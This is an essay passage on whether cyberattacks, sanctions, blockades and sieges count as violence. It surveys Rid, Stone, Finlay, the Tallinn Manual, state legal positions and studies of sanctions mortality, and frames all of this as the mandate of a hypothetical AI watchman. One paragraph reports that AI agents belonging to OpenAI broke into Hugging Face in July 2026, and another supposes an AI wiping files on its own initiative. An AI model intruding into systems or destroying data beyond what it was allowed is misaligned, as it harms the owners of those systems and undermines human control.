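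Rid argued that code can't injure a body by itself. It can only take over a machine, which has to supply the energy, because code "does not come with its own explosive charge". He also thought that violence is ultimately about the human body, whose weakness is a large part of why people form states. If both claims are right, a cyberattack can be violent only indirectly, and most cyberattacks are not violent at all.

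Rid even thought that cyberattacks reduce violence. In 1913 Arturo Giovannitti, an Italian-American union leader, insisted that sabotage meant disabling machinery for the length of a strike, without harming life or property. In practice it was often hard to stop a machine without breaking it, and strikes sometimes turned into street fights. A hacker can stop the machine by interfering with its software, without going near the factory.

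This point holds for much sabotage and spying, but it doesn't show that the remaining cases are nonviolent. Someone who kills people by opening a dam by hand also relies on the water's energy, just as a man who kills his wife by cutting her car's brakes relies on the car's. Few people would think these killings less violent because they are indirect, and it is hard to see why opening the dam by computer should be different. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning about poison in United States v. Castleman.

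*Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, an IEEE review of Rid's book of the same name, reports that he also claims violence by computer has less emotional impact. A hand grenade thrown into a crowd would shock people more than a hacked chemical plant blowing up, even if the explosion at the plant killed more people. That may explain why terrorists prefer grenades, but it doesn't give an AI tasked with preventing violence a reason to care less about the chemical plant.

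Rid's other claim about indirect violence is that violence by code can never become legitimate power. He takes from the political philosopher Alessandro Passerin d'Entrèves the idea that force stops being mere violence and becomes legitimate power when a sovereign uses it to enforce the law. Rid says little about why code can't make this change. A watchman that stopped wars by disabling weapons remotely, and that people accepted as a lawful authority, would seem to be a counterexample.

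### Breaking things without killing people

Rid's claim about the body is the most doubtful part of his argument. A reviewer in LSE's *Book Review* complains that he never discredits the view that violence can have other targets. John Stone, another King's College scholar, had already defended that view in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2012), where he accused Rid of conflating force, violence and lethality. In Stone's account, force causes physical change, and violence is the harm that force does to people or things, which need not be lethal.

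Stone's main example is a pair of American air raids on the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt in 1943. The bombers aimed to destroy the factories that made almost all of Germany's ball bearings. They killed 203 people on the ground in the first raid and 276 in the second, but these deaths were incidental. Stone argued that if violence had to be lethal, we would have to stop calling these raids acts of war.

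Stone's example is weak because Rid required only that an act of war be potentially lethal to somebody. The raids killed 479 people on the ground, so they meet that condition whatever their purpose. A better example would be a drone that destroys an empty bridge with nobody nearby. Most people would still call that violence, though of a less serious kind, and Stuxnet seems similar.

Stone also considered an objection that Rid had not made. If war requires physical force, typing hardly seems to qualify. He answered that technology can be a "violence multiplier". The point of a stiletto turns a gentle push into a deep wound, and a gas shell can kill people far downwind of where it lands. A cyberattack is a more extreme case, in which a few keystrokes lead to great damage.

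But the push on the stiletto drives the blade into the victim, while the force of a keystroke does none of the damage. The attacker could hit the key twice as hard, or dictate the command, and the result would be the same. If any small movement that starts a harmful chain of events is an act of force, then signing an eviction notice is one too. Stone is probably right that cyberattacks can be violent, but force isn't what makes them violent.

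Finlay (2018), in *Just War, Cyber War, and the Concept of Violence*, defines violence without requiring force. On his double-intent account, an attacker commits violence by intending destructive harm and choosing a technique that defeats the victim's defences. Stuxnet meets both conditions. One part of the program damaged the centrifuges, while another hid it from the security software that would have removed it. Finlay compares its makers to someone who poisons a victim in secret.

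On this account, a cyberattack can be violent without breaking anything physical. Someone who secretly corrupts a hospital's records destroys something valuable and gives the hospital no chance to save it. How bad this is depends on what the data was worth and to how many people, so wiping a database can be worse than smashing a building. Stealing secrets is not violent, because the thief gains the secrets and destroys nothing.

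A denial-of-service attack floods a computer with requests until nobody else can use it. Finlay compares this to blocking a road, and considers both usually a nuisance rather than violence. But blocking someone's way out of a collapsing building is violent, and so is a denial-of-service attack with a similar effect. In 2007, attackers used denial-of-service attacks against various Estonian institutions. Finlay would count this as violence if it damaged the institutions, harmed their users or left the country exposed to some other attack.

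A cyberattack can also be part of a larger act of violence. In September 2007 the Israeli Air Force sabotaged Syrian radar and then bombed a nuclear reactor. Finlay considers the sabotage as much a part of the violence as the bombs, even if the radar was only switched off for a while. An AI that agreed could act as soon as the radar failed, while the aircraft were still on their way, which would give it more time than if it treated the sabotage as a harmless interruption.

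Finlay's account is the most convincing of the three because it doesn't depend on where the energy comes from or how hard anyone pushes. But it requires the AI to determine what people intend, which is particularly difficult with computers. An employee clearing out an old server may type the same command as a saboteur wiping a new one. Finlay notes that victims often can't find out who attacked them, let alone why.

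### The effects test in international law

International lawyers have mostly applied an effects test, which classes an act by the harm it causes rather than by the intention behind it or the tool used. The standard reference is the *Tallinn Manual*, written by experts as part of a project that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the CCDCOE, launched in 2009. The first edition came out in 2013, and a broader one, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, followed. Neither is a treaty, but states and scholars regularly argue about their contents.

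In law, the effects of a cyberattack matter for two purposes. One is to decide when a state has broken the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), under the Manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its effects are analogous to those of a conventional armed attack. The 2023 edition gives the examples of causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area and crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control. How easily the damage can be measured also matters, and economic hardship alone is not an armed attack.

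States may use force in self-defence only against an "armed attack", which most lawyers take to mean a grave use of force. CCDCOE's *Self defence* explains that a cyber operation undoubtedly counts as one only if it kills or seriously injures a number of people, or significantly damages property. The United States, however, claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a hypothetical case about a hacked power grid, finds that the lack of destruction counts strongly against calling the hack an armed attack.

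The other purpose is to protect civilians once a war has started. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines "attacks" as "acts of violence against the adversary", and anyone carrying out an attack must avoid civilian targets and limit harm to bystanders. Michael Schmitt, the Manual's general editor, reads "violence" here to mean violent consequences. He points out that the treaty plainly covers chemical and biological weapons, even though they need not release physical force.

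Finlay objects that this reading is too broad if "violent consequences" just means serious harm, because unjust economies also cause harm. Lawyers limit the test by asking what harm an attacker could reasonably expect, and by excluding things like embargoes and propaganda. These limits are sensible, but the exclusions come from the treaty's history, not from the effects themselves, so a machine that assessed only effects would need separate rules for them.

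### Switched off, or deleted

Everyone agrees that a hack that sets a building on fire can be an attack. In *Wired Warfare 3.0*, Schmitt identifies two open questions: what else counts as an attack, and whether data is an "object" that the rules protect. The answers determine whether an army has attacked anything when it disables a city's bank computers for a week without damaging them, or deletes all the residents' pension records.

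*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, has the latest count. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published their views on international law in cyberspace. Of these, 24 mentioned the definition of an attack and 11 discussed the status of data.

| Question | Wider reading | Narrower reading | No settled view |
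|---|---|---|---|
| Can disabling a system be an attack without physical damage? | 12 states | 6 states | 6 states |
| Is data an object? | 7 states | 2 states | 2 states |

More states have endorsed the wider readings than the narrower ones, but most governments have said nothing on either question. States in the same column also disagree. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* collects many of their statements. France counts an operation as an attack if it stops equipment from working, even temporarily, and the other side has to act to restore it, for example by reinstalling a network. Costa Rica explicitly includes ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. Pakistan includes even disinformation that spreads fear and chaos among civilians.

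Israel defends the narrower reading. It argues that the law has always required physical damage, which is why nobody treats economic sanctions or psychological warfare as attacks. On this view, loss of function alone isn't enough, but cutting off the electricity to a military airfield can be an attack if the attacker expects an aircraft to crash as a result.

New Zealand's statement refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". CCDCOE places New Zealand among the states with the wider reading, but Biggio and Kastelic place it among those with the narrower one because they think the phrase covers only permanent loss. To avoid this ambiguity, the drafters of an AI's mandate to prevent violence should probably specify how long a system has to be down before its loss counts.

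CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* reports that most of the Manual's experts did not consider data an object, because objects are things one can see and touch. On this view, deleting data would fall outside the rules unless it had a physical effect or stopped a system from working. Mačák argues in *Military Objectives 2.0* that data should count as an object. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, warns that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, would create a serious gap in protection.

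The wider view seems right here. A soldier who burns the ledgers in a pension office destroys an object, and the pensioners may lose their income. They lose just as much if he deletes the same records from a server. If the test for violence isn't supposed to depend on the tool used, both acts should be classified the same way.

### Three cases

International law's definition of an "attack" covers only armed conflict, so it would not apply to a criminal gang in peacetime. But the people writing a watchman's rules could borrow that definition without the rest of the law. The table applies the main candidate definitions to Stuxnet, ransomware in a hospital and a large intrusion from 2026.

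| Test | Stuxnet | Hospital ransomware | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to people | No | If patients suffer | No injury reported |
| Injury or physical damage | Yes | If patients suffer | Only if it damaged equipment |
| Loss of function | Yes | Yes | Only if it disabled something |
| Finlay's double intent | Yes | Against the data, not the patients | Only if a person intended destruction |
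| Any intrusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Stuxnet is the easiest case to classify, because it counts as violence under every test except injury to people. Whether an AI tasked with preventing violence should have stopped it is a separate question, because Stuxnet's apparent purpose was to prevent Iran from building nuclear weapons. An AI that blocked it would presumably need another way to deal with that danger.

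Ransomware is harder to classify. Finlay compares the WannaCry ransomware attack to armed robbery, because the extortionist threatens to make the data useless to its owner. Kidnapping may be a closer comparison, because the extortionist has already taken the files and is selling them back, whereas an armed robber has only threatened to shoot.

When a cyberattack hits a hospital, the main worry is harm to patients rather than to files. Suppose a gang disables the computers to get money, an ambulance has to drive to another hospital half an hour away, and the patient dies on arrival. The gang would probably have been glad if she had lived, so by Boulding's test it did not intend her death. Finlay would presumably treat her like the Fenians' neighbours, as someone killed by violence against something else, here the hospital's data.

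It may also be impossible to prove that the attack killed her. Suppose 100 emergency patients are sent elsewhere and 12 die, when 10 would normally have died. The best estimate is that the attack caused two deaths, but nobody can say which two, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance. A prosecutor would struggle to link any one death to the gang. An AI trying to prevent the attack has an easier task, because it only needs to know beforehand that delaying treatment makes deaths more likely.

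In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion was large, but there were no reports of physical injuries. Germany and Costa Rica hold that entering a network and copying data is not in itself an attack, so in their view a breach like this would count as one only if it also damaged or disabled something.

Like the strict definition, Finlay's account covers only human agents, so it would miss an AI that wiped files on its own initiative. The effects test applies regardless of who or what caused the damage. That is a strong reason to prefer it in a mandate for a world full of AI agents, even if Finlay's account is closer to what people ordinarily mean by violence.

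### Cyber violence without physical effects

A 2024 European Union directive on violence against women treats some online acts as "cyber violence" even if they have no physical effect. A man who tormented his former girlfriend online might therefore have committed violence under the directive, while a state that shut down a foreign bank's computers might not have done so under Israel's reading of the law of war.

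The two bodies of law have different purposes, so they don't contradict each other. The directive is about what individuals do to one another, and its broad use of "violence" resembles the World Health Organization's, which includes psychological harm. Someone whose former partner humiliates her in front of everyone she knows may well suffer more than if he had slapped her.

But under the wider meaning, the machine would have to do a different kind of work. Protecting a power station requires knowledge of turbines and control software, while recognising online abuse would require reading private messages and judging whether a joke was welcome or whether a woman had agreed to let someone publish her picture. If a treaty only required the machine to prevent "cyber violence", it would be unclear which of these jobs the governments had in mind.

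### Forecasting harm or watching every computer

An effects test excludes most hacking, but an AI that has to act before the effects occur must predict them. The chain of causes between an attack and its harm can be long. Denmark, Norway, the United States and several other states accept that foreseeable indirect harm counts. The standard example is a cyberattack on an electricity network that cuts the power to a hospital and kills patients in intensive care.

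Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city has ten hospitals, each with a backup generator that fails one time in 50, independently of the others. If an attacker cuts off the city's electricity, each hospital has a 98% chance of keeping its power, and the chance that all ten do is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance that at least one loses power. If the attacker does the same to ten such cities, the chance that at least one hospital loses power rises to about 87%.

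The test in the law of war is whether harm was "reasonably expected", but CCDCOE notes little discussion of how foreseeable the harm must be. If the drafters set the threshold at 50%, a machine that judged each city separately would allow ten blackouts that each fell below it, although together they would very probably leave some hospital without power. The machine would need a rule for when several operations count as one. It would also have to predict how well nurses would cope during a blackout, which is harder than predicting how a generator will perform.

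Counting every intrusion as violence would remove the need for these forecasts. The machine would only have to check whether someone had entered a computer without permission. But to do this everywhere, it would have to monitor every phone, server and hospital scanner, and know who had permission to use each one. Consent would also matter here as much as it does for davidad's surgeon, because companies hire people to break into their systems and find the weaknesses.

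Governments would have their own reasons to object to a watchman that stopped every intrusion. France says that most of its military cyber operations gather information or jam an enemy's propaganda, and fall below the threshold of an attack. The watchman would end this kind of spying. Some people would welcome that, but the treaty would need the signatures of the states that spy most successfully, and they would have the most reason to object.

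The effects test still requires some surveillance, because an intruder who means to destroy a turbine may start the same way as one who means to copy a file. Stuxnet was also built to stay hidden. But Rid observes that code has no explosive charge of its own. If code can kill only by taking over a dangerous machine, the watchman could limit its search by guarding those machines and leaving most other computers alone. It could watch the controls of dams, reactors, aircraft and hospital equipment, and block commands that would cause a disaster, regardless of who sent them or why.

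That would cover the worst physical effects with much less spying on individuals. It would not protect bank accounts, medical histories or pension records, which can matter a great deal even though they don't control dangerous equipment. Drafters who wanted to include them could list the kinds of data whose destruction counts as violence. They could also require secure copies, from which the watchman could restore a deleted record without having to decide whether deleting it was violent.

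## Are sanctions, blockades and sieges violence?

Under the effects test, a hacker who kills hospital patients by blacking out a country has committed violence. A government can cause the same blackout by cutting off the oil supply to the country's power stations. Since January 2026, the United States has been doing something close to this to Cuba.

Cuba produces only about 40% of the crude oil it needs, and most of its imports used to come from Venezuela. Think Global Health's *Cuba's Health Care Buckles Under Fuel Blockade* reports that Venezuelan shipments fell by about half in 2024 and stopped at the start of 2026, after the removal of President Nicolás Maduro. Mexico soon suspended its shipments too, amid fear of American reprisals. On 29 January President Trump signed an order, *Addressing Threats to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (Federal Register, 2026), which lets his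 government charge extra tariffs on imports from any country that supplies Cuba with oil, even through intermediaries. The United States has also stopped tankers from reaching the island, according to IBTimes UK's *WHO Calls for End to US Oil Blockade* (2026). By June some power cuts lasted more than 20 hours.

The order threatens only customs duties, but many news reports call the result a blockade. A night watchman would have to know whether to treat it like a naval blockade or like a refusal to trade.

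### From siege to refusal

The table lists the main kinds of economic pressure, starting with the most direct.

| Practice | How it works | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Siege | Troops surround a place | Everyone, in both directions |
| Naval blockade | Warships turn vessels back | Shippers of every nationality |
| Comprehensive sanctions | A law bans nearly all trade with the target | The sanctioning country's own firms, and sometimes foreign ones |
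| Asset freeze | Banks lock the target's money | The owner of the money |
| Export controls | Sellers need a licence for certain goods | The controlling country's own exporters |
| Boycott | Many buyers stay away | Nobody |
| Refusal to trade | One seller says no | Nobody |

A measure lower on the list can do more harm than one above it. If a small country buys all its insulin from one company, that company could kill more people by refusing to sell than an army could with a siege that lets some supplies through.

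A siege is violence on almost any definition. Soldiers turn back or shoot anyone who tries to bring in food. Sieges fit Finlay's double-intent account well because the besiegers intend harm and close off every way to escape it.

A naval blockade also relies on weapons, though it seldom has to use them. The US Navy began blockading Iran's ports on 13 April 2026, stopped in June when the two governments reached a draft agreement, and resumed on 14 July when the agreement collapsed (Arab News, *US tightens Iran blockade with curbs on oil transfers at sea*). In one incident, an American aircraft told the crew of a cargo ship, the *Huda*, to leave part of the vessel and then fired at its stern. According to the military, 147 merchant ships have turned back when ordered to since July, and American forces have disabled five that didn't (Israel National News, *US disables cargo ship attempting to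 breach Iran blockade*). About 97% of these ships therefore complied without being fired on, so an AI that ignored threats would count only the five disabled ships as violence and miss most of the blockade.

Sanctions take effect when an official refuses a licence or a bank declines a payment, without anyone pointing a gun at a ship. If violence requires force against the victim or against people trying to reach him, sanctions aren't violence, and the line falls between the second and third rows of the table. This is the easiest line for a machine to check, since satellites can detect warships. But in the Cuban case, turning back a tanker would count as violence and frightening Mexico into not sending one would not, even though the power station runs out of fuel either way.

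### Economic force in international law

International lawyers have mostly not counted economic pressure as a use of force. When governments were drafting the UN Charter in 1945, Brazil proposed that its ban on force also cover "economic measures", and the other delegations rejected this. *Reconciling the Global North-South Divide on the Use of Force* (Batinga, 2024) describes how poorer countries kept returning to the idea. In 1952 Bolivia's delegate wanted the UN to treat it as aggression when one state deprives another of the resources it gets from fair trade. Dahomey (now Benin) later argued that industrial countries could destroy a developing country's independence by economic pressure alone.

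They won only part of the argument. A 1970 General Assembly declaration forbids states to coerce each other by economic means, but separately from the ban on force, and most commentators take this as evidence that the two are different. The Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression lists invasion, bombardment and the blockade of a country's ports or coasts by another country's armed forces, but not trade embargoes.

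The International Court of Justice considered economic pressure in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed rebels and mined Nicaragua's harbours. It had also cut off aid, sharply reduced its imports of Nicaraguan sugar and finally banned trade. The Court condemned the armed measures. It did not regard the economic ones as a breach of the general rule against interfering in another state's affairs, but it found that the embargo broke a friendship treaty between the two countries.

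Batinga wants to reopen the question because of cyberattacks. Traditionally, only the use of military weapons counted as force under the Charter, but many Western governments and scholars now judge hacking by its effects. Batinga argues that sanctions should be judged by their effects too. He doesn't think every sanction qualifies, but one might count as force if it is comprehensive and *extraterritorial*, meaning it also applies to people and companies in third countries, and its effects resemble those of a blockade or a major cyberattack.

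The first half of this argument is persuasive, because the main reason for preferring an effects test was that it applies whatever tool is used, and an embargo is a tool. The second half is less useful to an AI, because part of Batinga's case against extraterritorial sanctions is that most states already consider them illegal. An AI that had to know whether a sanction was illegal before it could tell whether it was violent would need much more than a definition of violence.

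In wartime, the attacker's intent also matters legally. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to starve civilians intentionally as a method of warfare, including by blocking relief supplies. *Naval warfare* (Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, 2026) adds that the law of naval warfare protects civilians on land from the effects of a blockade. *Blockade as war* (Chellaney, 2026) invokes the ban on starvation against the American blockade of Iran. But the crime exists only in armed conflict, so a peacetime embargo that caused the same hunger would not be a war crime.

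Even "blockade" is an imprecise word. Just Security's *Five "Blockades" and One Legal Problem* (2026) counts five blockade-style operations in the conflict between the United States and Iran, including Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz on 2 March. Each has a different legal basis. Finucane and Ingber (2026), in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, describe a deeper conflict between the old law of blockade, which covers how a country at war may stop neutral ships, and the Charter, which bans force against the neutral states those ships belong to. They argue that American attacks on such ships point to violations against four countries. Drafters who used the word in a treaty would bring this dispute into the treaty.

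### Do sanctions kill half a million people a year?

Whether sanctions count as violence would matter little if they seldom killed anyone. The most ambitious attempt to count the deaths is *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025), in *The Lancet Global Health*. It uses data from 152 countries between 1971 and 2021 to compare each country's death rates in years when it was under sanctions with those in years when it wasn't. It adjusts for trends that affect every country, such as better medicine, and for national differences in income, schooling, democracy and war.

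The problem is that countries under sanctions are often in trouble already. A government that starts a war or wrecks its own economy may attract sanctions and also let its hospitals decay. The economists tried to account for this in four ways.

1. They gave more weight to unsanctioned cases that resembled the sanctioned ones.
2. They checked the timing. Before economic sanctions began, infant death rates showed no significant difference. They were about 6% higher in the first three years of sanctions and about 10% higher from the seventh year on.
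3. They tested whether future sanctions "predicted" present deaths, which would suggest that bad health was leading to sanctions instead of the reverse. They did not.
4. They used votes in the UN General Assembly. A country that votes very differently from the United States is more likely to face American sanctions, and its voting record shouldn't affect the health of its babies in any other way.

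They found the largest effects for *unilateral* sanctions, here meaning those the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN. These sanctions raised the death rate of children under five by an estimated 8.4 log points, or nearly 9%, and that of people aged 60 to 80 by about 2.4%. If 100,000 young children die in sanctioned countries at this raised rate, about 92,000 would have died anyway and the sanctions account for the other 8,000.

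The estimate for all ages combined is 564,258 deaths a year from unilateral sanctions between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677), or 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries. About 106,000 people a year died in battle over the same period, and some estimates that include civilians put war's total toll at around half a million a year.

The interval is wide, and the real uncertainty is wider, because the interval is valid only if the method works. Governments don't impose sanctions at random, and countries that vote against the United States may also tend to have bad economic policies. The effect remained in most versions that controlled for some of these policies, but unmeasured causes could still explain it. Sanctions that restrict only things like travel or arms were also associated with higher death rates in several age groups, which is a reason for caution,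 since it is hard to see how a travel ban on generals would kill children. Such bans may accompany other measures, or they may be imposed on countries where conditions were already getting worse. The estimate could also be too low, because if sanctions kill by making people poorer, adjusting for income hides some of the deaths.

The finding on UN sanctions is also disputed. Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect, but warned that this doesn't prove there is none. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond national resilience*, praise their work but point to earlier research by Gutmann and colleagues in which UN sanctions substantially shortened lives. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a literature review, puts the loss at 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy. Two of the Rodríguez study's three authors received money from the Center for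 Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, during the research, and Rodríguez is an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. None of this makes the study's estimate wrong. Older work was mostly weaker. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) reviewed 185 sources and found only one that used quasi-experimental methods, which look for something close to a natural experiment. Broad sanctions probably do kill a great many people, but the estimate of 564,258 deaths is too uncertain to treat as exact.

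### The children of Iraq

The UN imposed sweeping sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. For years, both supporters and opponents of the sanctions assumed that hundreds of thousands of children had died as a result. One estimate of 500,000 became famous, and others went as high as a million.

Experts disagreed from early on about the death toll. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a study of Iraqi children's health in 2000, gives two estimates. Blacker and colleagues estimated that the 1991 war and the sanctions together caused 380,000 to 480,000 extra deaths of under-fives between 1991 and 1998. Mason and colleagues estimated at most 68,000 between 1991 and 1996. The periods differ, but the first estimate averages 47,500 to 60,000 deaths a year, at least four times the second, which averages no more than about 11,300.

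Later surveys cast doubt on the higher numbers. The most influential evidence came from a 1999 survey conducted while Saddam Hussein was in power. After his fall, researchers asked Iraqi women about the children they had borne and lost in the 1990s, and found no comparable surge in deaths. The demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Hussein's government had rigged the earlier data, and that child mortality had not risen much under sanctions. Sanctions may still have harmed Iraqis, but the best-known example of sanctions as mass killing rests on numbers that his government had strong reason to inflate.

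The figures from Cuba deserve similar caution. *Cuba quantifies impact of US oil blockade on children's health* (Andrea Rodríguez, Associated Press, June 2026) reported a claim by Cuban state media that the survival rate for children with cancer had fallen from 85% to 65% since January. The head of the World Health Organization later repeated the claim in Havana. But doctors usually measure cancer survival over several years, so a figure for the first few months can't be an ordinary survival rate. Bloomberg's *UN slams ‘unacceptable’ US sanctions causing child deaths in Cuba* (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief blamed American pressure for a jump in infant mortality. Some of Cuba's decline predates the fuel shortage, though. According to IBTimes UK, life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2020 to 74.4 in 2025, before the January restrictions.

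Even without an exact death toll, there is still good reason to think people are suffering. Operating theatres need electricity, and almost 100,000 Cubans are waiting for surgery, 12,000 of them children. PAHO (2026), the Americas' regional health agency, says that more than 32,000 pregnant women face higher risks because they have less access to ultrasound scans and emergency transport.

### Sanctions as a modern siege

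Philosophers have paid little attention to this subject, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* calls "curiously neglected". The main exception is the philosopher Joy Gordon. She argued in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"* (Gordon, 1999) that sanctions are "a bureaucratized, internationally organized form of siege warfare". The phrase quoted in her title comes from the political theorist Michael Walzer, who wrote that a besieging army tries to win by making the defenders watch their civilians die.

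She argued that both practices deprive a whole society of food, fuel and medicine. The army and the leaders take what is left, so the first to die are children, the old and the sick, whom soldiers are supposed to spare in ordinary warfare.

Gordon then responded to the defence that the deaths are unintended. Suppose a pilot bombs a military base and a stray bomb destroys a school. The raid would have been just as successful if the school had survived, so its destruction is a side effect. Sanctions, by contrast, are supposed to move the government by disrupting the economy, and people say they "didn't work" when they fail to disrupt it. She therefore concluded that the harm is intended.

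Gordon's argument is partly right by Boulding's test, which asks whether those who cause a harm would be glad if it didn't happen. A besieger would be disappointed to learn that the city had enough food for ten years. The same may be true of those who use sanctions to make people miserable enough to revolt, and Rodríguez and colleagues report that some American policymakers have acknowledged such a purpose. But a minister who imposes sanctions to stop a dictator from buying missiles could be delighted if every child stayed healthy, even though he intends to damage the economy. Gordon's argument shows that he intends the shortage of money, but it would take another argument to show that he intends the deaths.

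She quotes the main reply, by Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers, who gave three reasons for judging peacetime sanctions less harshly than sieges. Governments impose them to avoid a war rather than win one. The population may have consented to its leaders' policies or share responsibility for them. And with exemptions for food and medicine, sanctions do less damage than fighting. They compared war to the death penalty and sanctions to seizing someone's assets in a civil case.

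Gordon answered that seizing $1,000 from a prosperous family is a nuisance, but seizing it from a poor family may leave them without heating for the winter. Cold can kill, though more slowly than a bullet. She accepted that many black South Africans had supported sanctions against apartheid, but argued that their consent didn't cover anyone else, just as a boxer's agreement to be hit doesn't give anyone permission to hit other people. She was also sceptical that sanctions prevent much. The largest study then available found that they had contributed to success in about a third of cases, and the political scientist Robert Pape thought that they clearly deserved the credit in only about 5%.

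Other writers drew milder conclusions. *More Ethical than Not* (1999), a response to Gordon's companion article *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy*, blames the failures of sanctions on clumsy design and argues that newer ones are more precise. Gordon agreed that freezing a leader's foreign bank account raises none of the same problems, but she later criticised these "smart" sanctions too, and *In Defense of Smart Sanctions* (2012) replied to her criticism. Pierce (1996), in *Just War Principles and Economic Sanctions*, accepted that sanctions cause great suffering and concluded, using Haiti as his example, that a small military operation is sometimes better. That conclusion would be a problem for a watchman that must stop the operation and allow the sanctions.

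### Does anyone owe an enemy trade?

A simpler objection to Gordon is that it can't be violence to withhold what one was free to withhold. Nobody owes trade to an enemy. If a baker may refuse to sell bread to a man he dislikes, a country may surely refuse to sell oil to a government it dislikes.

Whether this works depends on the baseline. A country that loses its main trading partner is worse off than it was last year. But this comparison has the same flaw as it did for the slave who was beaten every day. The American trade embargo on Cuba is more than sixty years old. If the baseline is what usually happens, the embargo made Cubans worse off in the 1960s but no longer does, simply because it has lasted so long.

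Frankfurt's subtraction baseline, which asks how things would stand if the other side contributed nothing, gives steadier answers.

| American measure | Are Cubans worse off than if the United States did not exist? |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell American goods | No |
| Freezing Cuban money in American banks | Yes |
| Threatening tariffs on countries that send oil | Yes, if the threat stops the oil |
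| Turning back foreign tankers | Yes |

This changes the order of the first table. A freeze on one official's account does far less harm than a comprehensive embargo, but it takes something he already owned, while an embargo on one's own goods takes nothing from anybody. The test also explains what is wrong with a blockade apart from its use of armed force. A blockader prevents other people from trading, while someone who refuses to trade does not. A refusal leaves the victim free to look for another supplier, but a blockade closes off that escape, so it also fits Finlay's second condition.

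The tariff threat is the puzzling case. For Mexico, it is only a threat to buy less or to charge more for access to the American market, which wouldn't exist without the United States. By the subtraction test, then, the United States does Mexico no wrong. Mexico can choose to keep the market and drop Cuba. Each country is deciding with whom to trade, yet Cuba ends up without oil it would have had in a world without the United States. A rich enough country can therefore achieve the effect of a blockade through refusals to trade alone.

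The subtraction baseline also excuses too much. It would excuse the company that makes the only insulin if it withheld it, just as a similar test excused the mother who didn't feed her baby. And it is hard to apply to countries whose economies have developed together. Suppose a state sells its neighbour cheap gas for thirty years, until the neighbour has closed its coal mines, and then cuts off the supply in January. Without the seller, the neighbour would have had no gas but would still have its mines. To judge whether the neighbour is worse off, a machine would have to work out how those thirty years would have gone without the seller.

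A moral baseline doesn't solve the problem. If everyone has a right to enough food and medicine, anyone who cuts off the supply makes the victims worse off than they ought to be, but that right doesn't establish which country has to sell them food.

### Economic violence at home

Law on domestic abuse has gone further than the international law on sanctions, blockades and sieges. The Istanbul Convention, a 2011 Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, includes "economic violence" in its definition of domestic violence, alongside physical, sexual and psychological violence. The UK's Domestic Abuse Act 2021 lists economic abuse as a form of domestic abuse and defines it as behaviour that has a substantial adverse effect on someone's ability to acquire, use or keep money or other property, or to obtain goods or services.

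Suppose a man takes his wife's wages, hides her bank card and keeps ringing her employer until she loses her job. He may never touch her, but she can't leave because she can't pay for a bus ticket or a room. This looks more like a blockade than a refusal to trade. A refusal to trade is more like a neighbour declining to lend her money, which leaves her poor but doesn't stop her from earning it or asking someone else.

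The Act's definition works because it applies only to people with a personal connection, such as spouses and relatives. Between countries, the same words would cover almost everything. Sanctions are meant to have a substantial adverse effect on a government's ability to obtain goods, and ordinary tariffs have such effects too. Parliament also chose the word "abuse" where the Convention uses "violence". An English court can deal with an abusive husband under either word, but an AI that acts only on violence would protect his wife under the Convention's wording and perhaps not under the Act's.

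### Supervising trade policy

If sanctions count as violence, the AI would have to supervise world trade. Rodríguez and colleagues calculate that countries under unilateral sanctions made up 24.7% of the world economy between 2010 and 2022, up from 5.4% in the 1960s. The AI would have to judge every sanction, and then the tariffs and export licences that resemble sanctions. It could stop a tariff only by overruling the officials and courts that apply it, whereas it can physically disable a warship. If it acted against everything in the table, it would have to break boycotts too, so the labourers in the country where a few families own all the land, who have already lost the option of revolt, could not boycott either.

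Governments would also lose their main alternative to war. In 1990, peace activists pressed hardest for sanctions on Iraq because they wanted to avoid a bombing campaign. This argument is somewhat weaker under a watchman, which would prevent the war anyway. But countries would still want some way to punish a government that tortures its critics or breaks its treaties, and with both war and sanctions forbidden, they could do little except condemn it. The United States, which according to Batinga has imposed about three-quarters of the world's sanctions since the 1990s, seems very unlikely to sign.

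If sanctions don't count as violence, the AI would let one state use them to starve another. At present, a country that is running out of food can threaten to fight its way out, and its enemy has to take that into account. An AI that stopped the hungry country's navy but ignored the embargo would remove that threat and so protect the embargo.

Judging sanctions by their death toll would give the target's rulers an incentive to exaggerate or increase it. A dictator could publish false figures, as Saddam Hussein's government seems to have done, though a superintelligence might detect them. A harder case would be a dictator who really let more children die, by sending the remaining medicine to the army, so that the superintelligence would intervene against his enemies. He would bear a large share of the blame, but under the effects test only the number of deaths would matter.

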